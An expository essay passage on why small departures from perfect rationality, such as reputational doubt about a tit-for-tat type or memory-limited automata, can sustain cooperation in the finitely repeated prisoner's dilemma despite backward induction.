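# Small doses of irrationality as a source of cooperation in repeated games

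## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the argument for defecting throughout

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Economists and political scientists use the game to model price wars, arms spending and other cases where self-interest gets in the way of a common gain. Cooperation looks easier to sustain when the same two players meet repeatedly, because each can punish a betrayal later. But if both know in advance which round is the last, it follows by a short argument that perfectly rational players betray each other in every round. Since the early 1980s, game theorists have found that small departures from perfect rationality can overturn that conclusion. The finding matters for any players who reason imperfectly, whether people, firms or AI agents.

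Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times. The colleagues did not betray each other every time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematician John Nash read a draft of the results and remarked that people cannot reason backwards through a hundred moves. The name comes from a story Albert Tucker attached to the game, in which a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each leniency for confessing.

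### The game and the argument

Each player either cooperates or defects, and neither sees the other's choice before making their own. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, scaled the payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 to each player and mutual defection 0. That leaves two free numbers: *a*, the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, which is above 1, and *b*, the payoff for cooperating with a defector, which is below 0. With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = −1, a player's own payoffs are these:

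| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 1 | −1 |
| **Player defects** | 1.5 | 0 |

A player who defects gets 1.5 instead of 1 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. Defecting is therefore better whatever the other player does, but two players who reason this way get 0 each when they could have had 1 by cooperating. Kreps and colleagues also require *a* + *b* to be less than 2, where *a* is the payoff from defecting against a cooperator and *b* is the cooperator's payoff. Otherwise, the players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating.

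The two players now play *N* rounds, and both know *N*. After each round, each player sees what the other did, and a player's final score is the sum over all rounds. In a ten-round game, each player scores 10 if both always cooperate and 0 if both always defect.

The argument for defecting throughout uses backward induction, which means reasoning from the last round to the first and working out what a rational player does at each step. In round 10, the last round, neither player can retaliate later, so the round is just a single prisoner's dilemma and both defect. In round 9, each player can work out that the other will defect in round 10 whatever happens now. Their choices in round 9 therefore can't be rewarded or punished later, and both defect again. The same reasoning applies to round 8, and so on back to round 1.

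If one player plans to cooperate through round 9 and defect in round 10, the other can score 9 by doing the same, or 9.5 by defecting from round 9. The first player can anticipate this and so has a reason to defect from round 8. Game theorists call this movement of the first defection to earlier and earlier rounds unravelling. Each step gains half a point for the player who takes it, but once defection reaches round 1, both players score 0 instead of the 10 they would have earned by cooperating throughout.

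The argument requires more knowledge of the players the further back it goes. In the last round of a ten-round game, a player needs only to be rational. In round 9, a player must also know that the other is rational, since otherwise the other's last move might depend on what happens now. In round 8, each must know that the other knows this, and by round 1 the chain is nine layers deep. Theorists usually assume the whole chain by treating the players' rationality as common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The length of the game must also be common knowledge. The players must also keep believing in each other's rationality at every point the game might reach, and most of the argument's difficulties come from this requirement.

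A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each of which is a best reply to the other. A subgame-perfect equilibrium, the stricter concept that Reinhard Selten defended in 1975, also requires the strategies to be best replies from every point the game could reach, including points they never lead to. In the *N*-round game, subgame perfection requires both players to defect in every round, whatever has happened before. A Nash equilibrium can include plans to cooperate in situations that never arise. Against an opponent who always defects, for example, a player loses nothing by planning to cooperate if the opponent cooperates in round 15.

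The slack makes no difference to what the players do. If a Nash equilibrium included some cooperation, there would be a last round in which anyone cooperates. A player who cooperates in that round gets 0 in every later round, because both defect from then on. Switching to defection in that round and sticking to it would raise the player's payoff immediately and could not lower it later, since a player who always defects never gets less than 0 in any round. Cooperating was therefore not a best reply, so every Nash equilibrium has defection in every round of actual play. Abraham Neyman notes in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* that this is also true of correlated equilibria, in which players may tie their moves to outside signals such as a shared coin toss.

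### When nobody knows which round is last

Without a known last round, the argument for defecting throughout fails, and cooperation can be an equilibrium. Suppose that after each round the players meet again with probability *d*, and that both play grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects once, then defecting for the rest of the game. A player who keeps cooperating can expect a total of 1 + *d* + *d*² + … = 1/(1 − *d*). A player who defects gets *a* now and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is therefore at least as good whenever *d* is at least 1 − 1/*a*, which is one third when *a* is 1.5. The threat to defect forever is credible because once both players are doing so, neither can gain by stopping alone.

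With *d* = 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average, and a player can expect 10 points from cooperating and 1.5 from defecting. A game that lasts exactly ten rounds has the same stakes, the same average length and equally rational players. The only difference is that its players know in advance which round is the last.

Cooperation is only one of the possible outcomes here. The general result is the folk theorem, which Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) give in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. It holds that almost any outcome can be an equilibrium of a long enough relationship, provided each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others can force on them. In the proof, everyone follows an agreed pattern of play, and if someone departs from it, the others hold that player to that lowest payoff. When players care enough about the future, no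 short-term gain is worth this punishment. Punishing can also hurt the punishers, so versions of the theorem that require subgame perfection add further penalties for anyone who fails to punish.

In the prisoner's dilemma the minimum is 0, and the theorem allows many outcomes that nobody would call cooperation. For example, one player might defect in every third round while the other always cooperates. With the payoffs above, the exploiter averages about 1.17 per round and the victim about 0.33. The victim accepts this because the alternative is 0. Mutual defection in every round also remains an equilibrium, so an open-ended future makes cooperation possible for rational players but does not guarantee it.

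Gregory Kavka argued in 1983 that backward induction works as long as some upper limit on the number of rounds is common knowledge, and such limits are easy to find. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a shopkeeper, Jones, cannot make more than one sale a second or live for a thousand years, so he and his customer Smith can be sure that they will do business fewer than a trillion times. But they must cheat each other today only if they know a great deal more than that. The standard models assume that the players know the chance of continuing at every stage. If that chance ever falls to zero, Smith and Jones must know in advance exactly when their last transaction will be, and each must know that the other knows it. Nobody is in that position, so the argument for defecting throughout depends heavily on the assumption of a known last round.

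### Does the argument undermine itself?

Robert Aumann gave the best argument that rationality requires defection. In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), he proved that if the players' rationality is common knowledge in a game of perfect information, where players move one at a time and see every earlier move, they reach the backward-induction outcome. The repeated prisoner's dilemma does not meet this condition because players move simultaneously within each round, but the reasoning is close enough that the debate applies to it too.

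The theorem is impressive because Aumann assumes so little about a rational player, who need not maximize anything in particular and must only avoid choosing one option while knowing of another with a higher payoff. He assumes much more about what the players know. He also requires them to be rational at every point in the game, including points they know they will never reach. *Counterfactual conditional analysis using the Centipede Game* (Bilal, 2019) quotes Aumann's illustration from chess. To judge whether Black's queen is trapped if White pushes a pawn, we imagine the pawn pushed, whether or not White pushes it.

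Critics think this is where the argument goes wrong. Sugden (1991) sets out the problem with a short version of the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal invented. Player A can stop at once, in which case nobody gets anything, or can pay £1 so that the bank gives B £10. B can then stop, or pay £1 so that the bank gives A £10. Finally, A can stop, or pay £1 to give B another £10. Depending on where play ends, A and B finish with 0 and 0, −1 and 10, 9 and 9, or 8 and 19. Backward induction starts at the last move, where A would stop, since 9 beats 8. Knowing this, B would stop at the second move, since 10 beats 9. Knowing that, A stops immediately and both get nothing.

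But stopping is rational for A only if going on would be worse, and that depends on what B would do next. If A goes on, B sees a move she thought impossible for a rational opponent. She has to revise her beliefs, perhaps concluding that A is irrational or that A thinks B is. Let *p* be the probability she now gives to A throwing away another pound at the last move. She can expect 9 + 10*p* from going on and is certain of 10 from stopping, so she goes on if *p* is above one tenth. In that case, A was right to go on too.

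The definition of a rational player does not fix the value of *p*. Sugden concludes that anyone who assumes a common belief in rationality has also assumed something about how irrational people behave. Selten had supplied one such assumption, that departures from rationality are random slips, so one mistake is not evidence that another will follow. This would keep *p* small. Sugden does not find the assumption convincing as psychology, and it is hard to disagree, since someone who has made the same "slip" nine times in a row is probably not doing it by accident.

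The difficulty is worse in a long prisoner's dilemma. Under backward induction, each player is still certain after fifty rounds of mutual cooperation that the other will defect in round 51. Rabinowicz, in *Grappling With the Centipede*, calls this kind of confidence unreasonable on its face, although he defends backward induction for a limited class of games. Ken Binmore raised the objection in 1987, as did Pettit and Sugden (1989) in *The Backward Induction Paradox*. Reny (1995), in *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games*, argued from a particular game that rationality cannot remain a common belief throughout every way of playing it. If players can lose that belief, a rational player may have a reason to undermine it.

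In *On the Centipede Game* (1998), Aumann calls the objection unsound and offers a proof that avoids it. The proof requires players to be rational only at the moves they actually reach, so it does not depend on what B would infer from a surprising move. In Sugden's game, A never goes on at the last move, because that would mean knowingly taking 8 instead of 9. If play did reach that move, B must have gone on at the second move, knowing that A would stop and leave her with 9 when she could have had 10. That would be irrational at a move she actually reached, so play never gets past the second move. By the same reasoning, it never gets past the first.

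Aumann notes that this weaker condition does not lead to backward induction in every game. It does in the centipede, and similar reasoning works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, again because a player who always defects gets at least 0. In both games, common knowledge of rationality at the start leads to the backward induction outcome, and the charge of incoherence fails.

Binmore's point survives in a narrower form. In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, he maintains that rational players would not necessarily follow their backward-induction strategies after a departure from the expected path. Aumann's proof does not address this claim, because it treats knowledge as absolute certainty. What a player knows cannot turn out to be false, so the player is never surprised. If players have strong beliefs instead of certainty, a departure can surprise them, and they then need some view about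 what it means. Much of the dispute depends on how such terms are interpreted. In *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, Halpern (2016) built a single model in which both Aumann's theorem and an apparently contrary one by Robert Stalnaker are true. The two theorems rely on different interpretations of "if the player were to reach this point".

The argument for defecting throughout is sound if players are certain of each other's rationality, and certain of that certainty. Real players never are, so it matters what happens when they fall slightly short of it. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in repeated games when the number of stages is not commonly known*, showed that an exponentially small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation an equilibrium. The same departure also makes equilibria of approximately every other outcome that the folk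 theorem allows, including those that favour one player. Doubts about the other player's rationality raise the same questions of how small a departure is enough to change the outcome, and whether it moves the players towards cooperation or towards something worse.

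## The reputation argument: a small chance of a committed cooperator

Backward induction works because nothing a player does now can change what the other will do later. It fails if a move today can change what the other player expects tomorrow, and Kreps and colleagues built their 1982 model on this possibility. In many experiments with the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, people had commonly cooperated for a while and finished with more than the 0 that theory predicts. Kreps and colleagues showed that self-interested players who reason perfectly can do the same if one has a slight doubt about what kind of player the other is. Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, calls this the first example of a reputation effect, and the 1982 paper is well enough known that economists call Kreps and his colleagues the Gang of Four.

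### One player might be committed to tit-for-tat

Two players, Row and Column, play *N* rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and both know *N*. Column is rational, and both players know it. Row is probably rational too, but there is a small chance *p* that she can play only tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying Column's previous move. Row knows which kind of player she is, but Column knows only *p*, and Row is aware of this.

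A player might plausibly suspect an opponent of following tit-for-tat. The rule is simple, and Kreps and colleagues note that it had recently won a tournament of strategies for the prisoner's dilemma run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. A player who follows it need not be foolish, either. The same results hold in a version of the model where Row can play anything she likes but has, with chance *p*, unusual payoffs that make tit-for-tat her best strategy.

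Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, points out that a model with many tit-for-tat players (a large *p*) assumes the problem away, since players benefit from cooperating with someone who is very likely to reciprocate. Surprisingly, a small *p* can also be enough. When *p* is 1%, there is a 99% chance that both players are rational and neither is committed to a strategy. They cooperate anyway, because Column cannot be sure that Row is rational.

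### Beliefs and sequential equilibrium

Subgame perfection is not much help here because it applies only where a smaller game begins, and none begins while Column is unsure which Row he is facing. In *Sequential Equilibria*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) proposed instead that every decision must be part of an optimal strategy for the rest of the game, given what the player believes about how the game has gone so far. A sequential equilibrium therefore specifies the players' beliefs as well as their strategies.

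Kreps and Wilson give a shorter account of the definition in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982). Whenever a player has to move, that player must have some estimate of what has happened so far. In the tit-for-tat model, this is Column's current estimate of the chance that Row is committed, which is Row's reputation. The estimate must fit the strategies, so the player updates it by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. The player's strategy must also be the best one available from that point on, even at points the players will never reach if they follow the equilibrium.

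Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose Column cooperated in the last round and puts Row's chance of being committed at 10%. Suppose also that a rational Row would cooperate in this round half the time. In 100 such situations, Column should expect a committed Row to cooperate in 10, a rational Row to cooperate in 45 and a rational Row to defect in 45. If Row cooperates, he is in one of the first 55 situations, so his estimate rises to 10 in 55, or about 18%. If she defects, it falls to zero. But if a rational Row were certain to cooperate, his estimate would stay at 10% after she cooperated.

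Bayes' rule gives no answer after a move that should have been impossible, because applying it would mean dividing by zero. Sugden found the same gap in backward induction. Kreps and colleagues close it by making the committed Row unable to play anything except tit-for-tat. Column can then apply Bayes' rule if Row's move fits tit-for-tat and conclude that she is rational if it doesn't, so Column always has a definite belief. Other models don't always determine beliefs in this way. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* is about a monopolist who may or may not enjoy fighting off competitors, and Kreps and Wilson had to choose what competitors would conclude from certain unexpected moves. They admit that their choice is "somewhat arbitrary".

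### A three-round example

A three-round game is short enough to solve by hand. Let *a* = 1.5 and *b* = −1 as before, and let *p* be 45%. The doubt has to be large because the game is so short.

Round 3 is the last, so Column defects and so does a rational Row. A rational Row also defects in round 2, since Column will defect in round 3 whatever she does. Column's choice in round 2 therefore depends on how likely he thinks it is that Row is committed. If she is, cooperating earns him 1 in round 2 and 1.5 from defecting in round 3, while defecting in round 2 earns him 1.5 and then nothing, so he gains a point by cooperating. If she is rational, he loses a point by cooperating. So he cooperates in round 2 only if he thinks there is at least a 50% chance that she is committed.

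In round 1, Column cooperates. A rational Row who defects gets 1.5, but she reveals that she is not committed and gets nothing afterwards. If she cooperates, she gets 1, plus another 1.5 in round 2 if Column is still cooperating by then. She would therefore like to pass for a tit-for-tat player. But if she always imitated one, Column would learn nothing from her cooperation. His estimate would stay at 45%, he would defect in round 2, and she would have given up half a point for nothing. If she never did, cooperation in round 1 would convince Column that she was committed, and she could get 2.5 by imitating instead of 1.5 by defecting at once.

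The equilibrium lies between the two. A rational Row cooperates in round 1 with probability 9/11, so Column sees cooperation 90% of the time. Half of those cases come from a committed Row, so when Column sees cooperation, his estimate that Row is committed rises from 45% to 50%. At 50% he is indifferent, and he cooperates in round 2 with probability 1/3. This makes a rational Row indifferent in round 1, since cooperating earns her 1 plus a third of 1.5, which equals the 1.5 she would get by defecting at once. Column also cooperates in round 1, because he expects 1.475 from cooperating and 1.35 from defecting.

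If Column were certain that Row was rational, both players would defect in all three rounds. Because Column has some doubt, a rational Row usually cooperates in the first round, although she plans to defect in the second. In a longer game, she has more to lose by revealing that she is rational, so she does better to imitate the committed cooperator with certainty for a long opening stretch.

### The proof

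Kreps and colleagues prove in eight steps that the complicated play near the end of the game cannot last longer than a fixed number of rounds, however long the game is. They do not describe the long game's equilibria in full because this final part is so complicated.

If it ever becomes common knowledge that Row is rational, the two players are in an ordinary finite prisoner's dilemma. Backward induction then applies, so both defect until the end and get 0. This prospect gives a rational Row a reason to cooperate. Column does not need to threaten her, because once she reveals that she is rational, neither of them has any reason to cooperate again.

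A rational Row therefore always defects in the round after Column defects (step 2). A tit-for-tat player would defect in that round, so Row would reveal that she is rational if she cooperated. She would also score less in that round.

Steps 3 and 4 give a lower bound on Column's expected score. Let *q* be Row's current reputation and *n* the number of rounds left, and suppose that Column cooperated in the previous round. He could cooperate until Row defects and then defect for the rest of the game. Against a committed Row, this earns him *n*. Against a rational Row, it earns him *b* at worst, because she can betray him only once. So he can expect at least *qn* + *b*, and his equilibrium strategy must do at least as well. If he defected in the previous round, Row will defect in this one whether she is committed or rational. He must then accept one betrayal to restart cooperation, which lowers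 the bound to *q*(*n* − 1) + 2*b*.

Column's floor implies one for Row (step 5). If she plays tit-for-tat, Column can exploit her once, but he has to let her exploit him before he can do it again, so she finishes within *a* − *b* of his score, or 2.5 points in the example. Column's floor still holds when a rational Row plays tit-for-tat, since he does no worse against that than against her equilibrium strategy. Row can therefore secure at least *q*(*n* − 1) + 3*b* − *a* by playing tit-for-tat.

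Step 6 compares this with her payoff from defecting on a cooperating Column. Defecting earns at most *a*, followed by 0 for the rest of the game. Cooperating earns at least *b* now, plus the secured amount from the next round on. With a reputation of 10% and 100 rounds to go, defecting is worth at most 1.5, while cooperating is worth at least 4.3 even under the most pessimistic assumptions. In general, a rational Row copies tit-for-tat with certainty as long as more than (2*a* − 4*b* + 2*q*)/*q* rounds remain. Since both kinds of Row behave the same way during these rounds, Column learns nothing from watching her, and her reputation stays at *p*.

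Column spends the whole stretch facing a player who behaves like tit-for-tat. He doesn't need to believe that she is committed because, as Rasmusen puts it, he does not care what the truth is as long as she keeps pretending. Defecting against tit-for-tat loses him points. One defection followed by a return to cooperation earns him *a* + *b* over two rounds, or 0.5, instead of 2. If he defects for longer before returning, he loses at least a point for each round of defection. A rational Column would accept such losses only if he could make them up later. But the closing phase has a fixed length, which limits how much he can gain there and therefore how often he defects before it (step 7).

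Together, these steps give an upper limit on the number of rounds in which anyone defects. The limit depends on *a*, *b* and *p*, but not on *N*. If the limit is 236 rounds, both players cooperate in at least 764 rounds of a 1,000-round game and at least 9,764 rounds of a 10,000-round game.

The last step strengthens the result by excluding dominated equilibria. One equilibrium dominates another if it is better for at least one player and worse for none. If an equilibrium includes defection before the closing phase, the players can skip that defection and carry on as if it had never happened, which gives another equilibrium that dominates the first. So in undominated equilibria, nobody defects while more than 1 + (2*a* − 4*b* + 2*p*)/*p* rounds remain. With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = −1, the results of Kreps and colleagues are as follows.

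| Chance *p* of a tit-for-tat player | Undominated equilibria: no defection while more than this many rounds remain | Any sequential equilibrium: most rounds in which anyone defects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 29 |
| 0.1 | 73 | 236 |
| 0.01 | 703 | 2,306 |
| 0.001 | 7,003 | 23,006 |

Under the folk theorem, mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Mailath stresses that doubt about a player's type adds a cooperative equilibrium and, in a long enough game, also removes the one in which everyone always defects. This depends on which committed type the player might be, since Fudenberg and Maskin showed that other types lead to other outcomes.

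### How large must the chance be?

The table shows that at *p* = 0.01 the theorem guarantees nothing in a game of 700 rounds, but Kreps and colleagues say that their bounds are loose. When *p* is close to 1, for example, the formula allows defection in the last ten rounds, although Column should then defect only in the last one. The bounds are loose because the method assumes the worst for the cooperating player at every step and adds up the losses. Rasmusen mentions an unpublished model by Wilson in which a firm fights off new competitors to look tough. The firm keeps up the act until seven periods from the end, although the chance that it really is tough is only 0.008. These numbers don't carry over, because the game is different, but they suggest how far a worst-case bound can be from the real length of a closing phase.

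A simpler calculation, which is not in the 1982 paper, gives a better feel for the size of doubt that matters. Suppose, pessimistically, that every rational opponent defects in every round. Column is choosing between two plans. He can always defect, which earns him *a* in the first round if Row is committed and nothing otherwise, so he can expect *pa*. Or he can cooperate until the last round, switching to defection at once if Row betrays him. If Row is committed, he gets 1 in each of the first *N* − 1 rounds and *a* in the last. If she is rational, he loses −*b* in the first round and breaks even from then on. His expected score is

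*p*(*N* − 1 + *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*.

The *pa* is common to both plans and drops out. Cooperating is better if *p*(*N* − 1) + (1 − *p*)*b* is above zero, which means that

*p* > −*b*/(*N* − 1 − *b*).

With *b* = −1 the right-hand side is 1/*N*, so the chance must be above 50% in a game of two rounds, above 10% in a game of ten and above 1% in a game of a hundred. By cooperating in the first round, Column risks one betrayal for the chance of a cooperative partner in all the remaining rounds. A longer game increases the possible gain but not the possible loss, so he can accept worse odds.

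Rasmusen does the same kind of calculation for a game of 10,001 rounds, in which Row has a 1% chance of being committed to grim trigger and otherwise always defects. His payoffs are 5 for mutual cooperation, 10 for defecting on a cooperator and −5 for being defected on. Column can expect about 495 points from cooperating until the last round and 0.1 from always defecting. Cooperating until the last round has the higher expected payoff whenever the chance that Row is committed is above 1 in 10,001, so 1% is about a hundred times what is needed.

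The choice of grim trigger matters a little because Column has another option against tit-for-tat. He can defect in round 1 and see whether Row cooperates. If every rational Row defects from the start, a Row who cooperates must be committed, and Column can restore her cooperation by cooperating in round 2 while she defects. This fails against grim trigger, which never cooperates again after a defection. If the committed type plays grim trigger, the threshold is exact, and an equilibrium in which every rational player defects throughout exists if and only if the chance of a committed player is at or below it. For example, a 5% chance of a grim-trigger player does not rule out defection in every round of a ten-round game.

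The assumption that rational opponents always defect is too pessimistic for games above the threshold. Once Column has reason to cooperate, a rational Row has reason to imitate the committed type, which makes cooperating even better for Column. So the threshold shows when defecting throughout stops making sense, but not how many rounds of cooperation will follow. The 1982 bounds give only a conservative estimate of that number.

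Both calculations show that the dose can be small only if the game is long. Weinstein and Yildiz (2016) state the general point in *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games*. In a game of fixed length, the players' equilibrium payoffs approach what they would get by defecting throughout as the chance of a committed type shrinks towards zero. But if that chance is fixed, however small, cooperation eventually prevails as the game gets longer. Whether a little irrationality is enough for cooperation therefore depends on the number of rounds. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a committed type is far too small to matter much in a ten-round game, a common length in laboratory experiments such as Andreoni and Miller's *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, which tested the model on people.

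### When both players know that nobody is committed

So far Column has had a real doubt about Row. Kreps and colleagues show that the players can cooperate even when he has none.

The example has three possible states of the world. Row is a tit-for-tat player in state 1 and rational in states 2 and 3. She knows which kind of player she is, but if she is rational, she cannot tell state 2 from state 3. Column can recognize state 3 but cannot tell state 1 from state 2. For illustration, the three states could have probabilities of 1%, 9% and 90%.

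Most of the time the players are in state 3. Row is rational and Column knows it, so neither of them thinks there is a tit-for-tat player in the game. But Row thinks there is a 1 in 11 chance that the state is 2, in which case Column would put the chance that she is committed at 10%. So she plays tit-for-tat until near the end, hoping that Column will think she might be committed. Column knows she isn't, but he acts as if she might be, because Row will keep cooperating as long as she thinks her act might be working, and he profits from that too.

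In a fourth state, the doubt is one level higher. Row is rational, Column knows this, and Row knows that he knows. But Column isn't sure that Row knows he knows. Row plays tit-for-tat although she is certain that Column doesn't believe she is a tit-for-tat player. She expects him to cooperate, and he does, because as far as he knows, she still thinks he might believe it. Kreps and colleagues add that one could keep adding levels of doubt forever. As long as it is not common knowledge that Row is not a tit-for-tat player, cooperating remains rational until near the end of a long game.

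Surprisingly, a doubt can change what players do even when it is far from the facts. Rasmusen gives a simpler example with only one round of play. A firm is deciding whether to enter a market, and the incumbent will give way if it knows that the entrant is strong. Suppose that the entrant is strong and the incumbent has learned this. The entrant would gain 40 by entering, but it does not know that the incumbent knows. It thinks there is a 90% chance that the incumbent does not know and would fight, in which case the entrant would lose 10. Its expected loss from entering is 5, so it stays out. Both firms know that the entrant is strong. If this were common knowledge, the entrant would enter and the incumbent would give way.

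Backward induction in a long prisoner's dilemma is especially sensitive to gaps of this kind because it needs so many layers of knowledge. In the three-state and four-state examples, the gap concerns a type of player who almost certainly does not exist. Kreps and colleagues give no bounds on how many rounds the players would need in these cases.

In state 3, the players cooperate even though both are rational and neither suspects the other of being irrational. This may surprise people who think of the 1982 result as being about irrational players. The players cooperate because, at some level of their beliefs about each other, they are no longer certain. To take advantage of that uncertainty, both have to reason flawlessly about several layers of belief.

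### When the doubt is about payoffs

A tit-for-tat player is odd from an economist's point of view, because no set of payoffs for a single round, added up over the game, would make a rational player follow tit-for-tat whatever happens. Kreps and colleagues therefore tried a second model, in which each player is certain to be rational but may have different payoffs from those in the table.

In this model, each player thinks there is a small chance that the other enjoys mutual cooperation, so that the other's payoff from defecting against a cooperator, *a*, is below 1. A player with *a* = 0.8 would rather cooperate with a cooperator and get 1 than defect and get 0.8. Kreps and colleagues report that this game has an equilibrium in which both players cooperate until the last few rounds. If either player defects, the other takes this as proof that the defector has ordinary payoffs, and both defect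 from then on.

The result needs two conditions that the tit-for-tat model did not. The first is that each player must think the other might enjoy cooperation. Suppose that only Column might enjoy it, and that it is common knowledge that Row has ordinary payoffs. Row will defect in the last round. Column gains nothing from cooperating with a defector, however much he enjoys mutual cooperation, so he will defect too, and cooperation unravels from there as before. This argument fails if Row might be playing tit-for-tat, because a tit-for-tat player returns a favour even in the last round.

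The other condition is the more serious one, as Kreps and colleagues say. The game now also has equilibria in which cooperation never starts, so even two players who both enjoy mutual cooperation may fail to achieve it. With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = −1, a player in a single round does better by cooperating only if the chance that the other will cooperate is above five in six. If each expects the other to defect, both defect, and both expectations prove correct. Nothing in the model guarantees that players will settle on the cooperative equilibrium, even though it is better for both of them. The first model leads to cooperation in every sequential equilibrium of a long game because a tit-for-tat player starts by cooperating, whatever they expect the other player to do.

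Three decades later, Weinstein and Yildiz derived the stronger result from doubts about payoffs after all. They construct a "twin" of the tit-for-tat player. She can play any strategy, and she maximizes the sum of her payoffs from each round like anyone else. But she does not know what her payoffs are, and she believes her choices will make a real difference to her only if she has met one of a few rare kinds of opponent. Given what she believes about those opponents, tit-for-tat is her only sensible plan. Column has the same reasons to cooperate with a possible twin as with a possible tit-for-tat player, so the 1982 argument still works.

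This construction is ingenious, but it is hard to believe that many real players are like the twin. Her beliefs are intricate, and describing them takes many additional hypothetical types, especially in a long game. Weinstein and Yildiz also say they do not know how far the construction would work for players who know their own payoffs. It shows that tit-for-tat behaviour is logically compatible with full rationality, but a habit or a sense of fairness seems a more likely reason for anyone to actually follow the rule.

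Their paper also shows that uncertainty about payoffs does not always lead to cooperation. If it is common knowledge that everyone's payoffs for each round are close to those of the prisoner's dilemma, though nobody knows them exactly, the only sequential equilibrium is for everyone to defect in every round, however long the game is. How close the payoffs must be depends on how much a player gains by defecting. In the running example, defecting always gains at least half a point, so the result holds if payoffs can differ from those in the table by at most slightly less than a quarter of a point.

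A small chance that a player departs greatly from the standard assumptions can affect cooperation more than the certainty that both players depart from them slightly. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the other player will always return cooperation, even when defecting would earn more, can sustain cooperation for almost all of a very long game. But if both players are certain to be slightly nicer than the standard model assumes, by a tenth of a point in every payoff, and each knows this about the other, they defect in every round.

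## The limited-memory argument: players who cannot use every strategy

The reputation argument depends on some doubt, however slight, about what kind of player the other is. A second argument explains cooperation without that doubt. Both players care only about their own payoffs, each knows this about the other, and both know *N*. The only change to the standard model is that some strategies are too complicated for the players to carry out. Neyman introduced the argument in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985).

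A strategy for a repeated game has to cover everything the other player might do. In a three-round game, a player must plan a first move, a second move for each of the two things the other might have done in round 1, and a third move for each of the four ways the other might have played the first two rounds. That makes seven decisions and 2⁷, or 128, strategies. In *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Neyman points out that writing down the number of strategies for a hundred-round game would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books. Backward induction assumes that players can use any of these strategies, but no person or computer could carry out most of them. It is therefore reasonable to ask what rational players would do if they could use only some.

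### Strategies as machines

Aumann suggested in 1981 that theorists could model a player of limited ability as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, one of which is its starting state. Each state determines a move. After each round, the machine's current state and the other player's latest move determine its next state. The machine's size is its number of states.

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger need only two states each, as Rubinstein (1986) shows in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*:

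| Machine | State | Move | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 (start) | Cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| | 2 | Defect | 1 | 2 |
| Grim trigger | 1 (start) | Cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| | 2 | Defect | 2 | 2 |

The machines differ only in what happens in state 2 when the other player cooperates. Tit-for-tat goes back to cooperating, while grim trigger keeps defecting.

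A machine's only record of the past is its current state. A tit-for-tat machine is in the same state after one round of mutual cooperation as after fifty, so its next move cannot depend on how many such rounds have passed. A player who wants to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the hundredth needs a much larger machine, with a separate state for each round.

Each player chooses a machine before the game starts, and the machine then plays every round. Players are perfectly rational in choosing among the machines they are allowed. Rubinstein stresses that he considers only how hard a rule is to operate, not how hard it is to work out which rule is best. The players are like managers who can find the ideal policy but have to give their staff instructions short enough to remember.

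### A player who cannot count to the last round

Suppose that Column plays grim trigger and Row chooses a machine with *m* states. Column cooperates until Row's machine defects, so until then the machine's next state depends only on its present one. If the machine cooperates for *m* rounds, it must return to a state it has already used by round *m* + 1 at the latest. It then repeats a loop of cooperating states for the rest of the game. A machine with *m* states must therefore defect within its first *m* rounds or never.

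In a game of 100 rounds with *a* = 1.5, a player who first defects in round *t* earns *t* − 1 points from the earlier rounds, 1.5 in round *t* and at most 0 after that. With 99 states, the best time to defect is round 99, which earns 99.5, less than the 100 from cooperating throughout. With 100 states, a player can wait until round 100 and earn 100.5. So if both players have at least two states and at most 99, grim trigger is a best reply to itself and they cooperate in every round. If they have 100 states or more, the memory limit alone no longer sustains cooperation in every round.

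Tit-for-tat can also be an equilibrium when both players use it, and *Rationality and Complexity*, a set of slides for a University of Illinois course on complexity, gives the same range of machine sizes for this case, from two states to *N* − 1. A player who defects against a tit-for-tat machine can return to cooperation afterwards, but ends up with fewer points than from steady cooperation. Players need at least two states because a one-state machine always makes the same move, and if only one-state machines are available, each player does best by always defecting.

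Only one of the players has to be unable to count to the end of the game. Suppose Row has at most 97 states and Column has no limit. Row plays grim trigger, and Column cooperates for 99 rounds and defects in the last, which earns Column 100.5 and Row 98. Row would do better to defect first, in round 99, but the latest she can do so with 97 states is round 97. That would earn her only 97.5, so she does better to keep playing grim trigger and accept Column's defection. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) describes an equilibrium of this kind between a player whose payoff is reduced by using memory and one whose payoff is not.

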